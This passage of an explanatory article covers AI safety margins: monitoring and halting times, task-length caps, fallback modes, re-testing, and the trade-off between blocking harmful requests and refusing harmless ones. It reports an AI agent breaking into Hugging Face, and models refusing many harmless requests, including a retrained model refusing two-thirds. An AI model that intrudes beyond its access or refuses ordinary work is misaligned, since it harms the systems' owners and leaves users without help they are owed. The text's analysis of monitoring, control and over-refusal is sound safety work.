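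OpenAI took similar steps after an agent running on its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. It paused some work with models that could run code or reach the internet and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Its new monitoring is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company announced in November that it trains models offline and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

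These times matter for actions that can't be undone. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make 360 calls in 30 minutes and another seven in 35 seconds. Monitoring on that timescale can limit a long campaign, but only a permission check or a block before the call can stop a single irreversible payment.

### Shorter tasks, simpler modes and new tests

Capping the length of tasks is another remedy, but it works only if the chance of breaking a rule at each step rises with length, so that a fresh start lowers it, or if a person checks the work between runs. If the chance stays at 0.1% per step and nobody checks the work, a run of 10 steps has a 1% chance of a violation and a run of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance. Splitting the long run into ten short ones leaves the total at 9.5%. A fresh start can also erase warning signs from earlier in the conversation.

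A system can fall back to a simpler mode when conditions leave the range that its developer tested. An agent that normally pays invoices might only draft payments for a person to approve when its context passes the cap, the language is untested, or a CUSUM alarm sounds. The fallback should hide the payment tool, because telling the model not to use the tool isn't enough. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused fewer harmful requests when a tool was visible to them, even with instructions to answer in words.

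A developer also has to test again after each change, including changes meant to improve safety. The two later training stages of Tulu 3 apparently removed about 60% of the margin that fine-tuning had added. The Code calls for lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Developers can define these points by time, training compute, user access or the tools available.

Small re-tests can miss a loss of safety margin. If a change doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 requests on each version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Running the same requests on both versions and comparing the results in pairs can reduce that number. The new test should include the combinations of stresses that had the worst results last time, because a change that looks harmless in short English conversations may have used up the remaining margin under other conditions.

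### The cost in refused harmless requests

Wider margins take more money and time. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Users also get less help when a more cautious model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones score 0 on average and harmful requests score 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.5 misses 6.7% of the harmful requests and refuses 6.7% of the harmless ones. Lowering it to 0.5 cuts the misses to 0.6% but raises refusals of harmless requests to 31%. If 100 of every 10,000 such requests are harmful, the lower threshold stops about six more harmful requests and refuses about 2,400 more harmless ones. Real models can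 refuse an even larger share. After retraining against attacks, Gemma-3-4B refused two-thirds of harmless requests.

The trade-off is strict only while harmful and harmless requests stay equally hard to tell apart. If training raised the average score of harmful requests from 3 to 4, the original threshold of 1.5 would miss only 0.6% of them and refuse the same 6.7% of harmless requests.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, investigated why models refuse look-alikes even when the training data labels them correctly. Each training example pulls a model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients of harmful examples were similar to one another, so their pulls added up. These gradients were also closer to the gradient for refusing a look-alike than to the one for answering it.

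The paper measures the balance for each look-alike as

refusal preference = ln(probability of refusing) − ln(probability of the helpful answer)

and derives the approximate change from one training step on harmful examples:

change = step size × (A + R)

Here A is the effect along the few directions the harmful examples share, and R is the effect along all other directions. If A is positive and larger than the size of R, the look-alike moves towards refusal. A look-alike with a preference of −1 is 2.7 times as likely to get the helpful answer as the refusal. After 200 steps that each add 0.01, the preference is +1 and the odds have reversed, although nobody trained the model to refuse that request.

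The proposed remedy, GOAL, removes the shared harmful directions from the look-alikes' gradients and trains the model to represent the two groups further apart. The harmful examples still affect training as before, so the first step only stops the look-alikes from adding to that effect. Compared with the next-best methods, GOAL improved the handling of look-alikes by up to 14.03% and safety by up to 1.20%, in relative terms. These are the largest gains across several models and benchmarks, and may not come from the same model. They suggest that a developer can modestly reduce needless refusals without giving up safety.

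A company can also reduce the burden by giving vetted users, such as biologists, a version with looser safeguards. That version has a different safety margin, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have covered such trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary public release. Vetting makes an attack by the user less likely, but it doesn't protect against instructions that a stranger has planted in a document the user asks the model to read.
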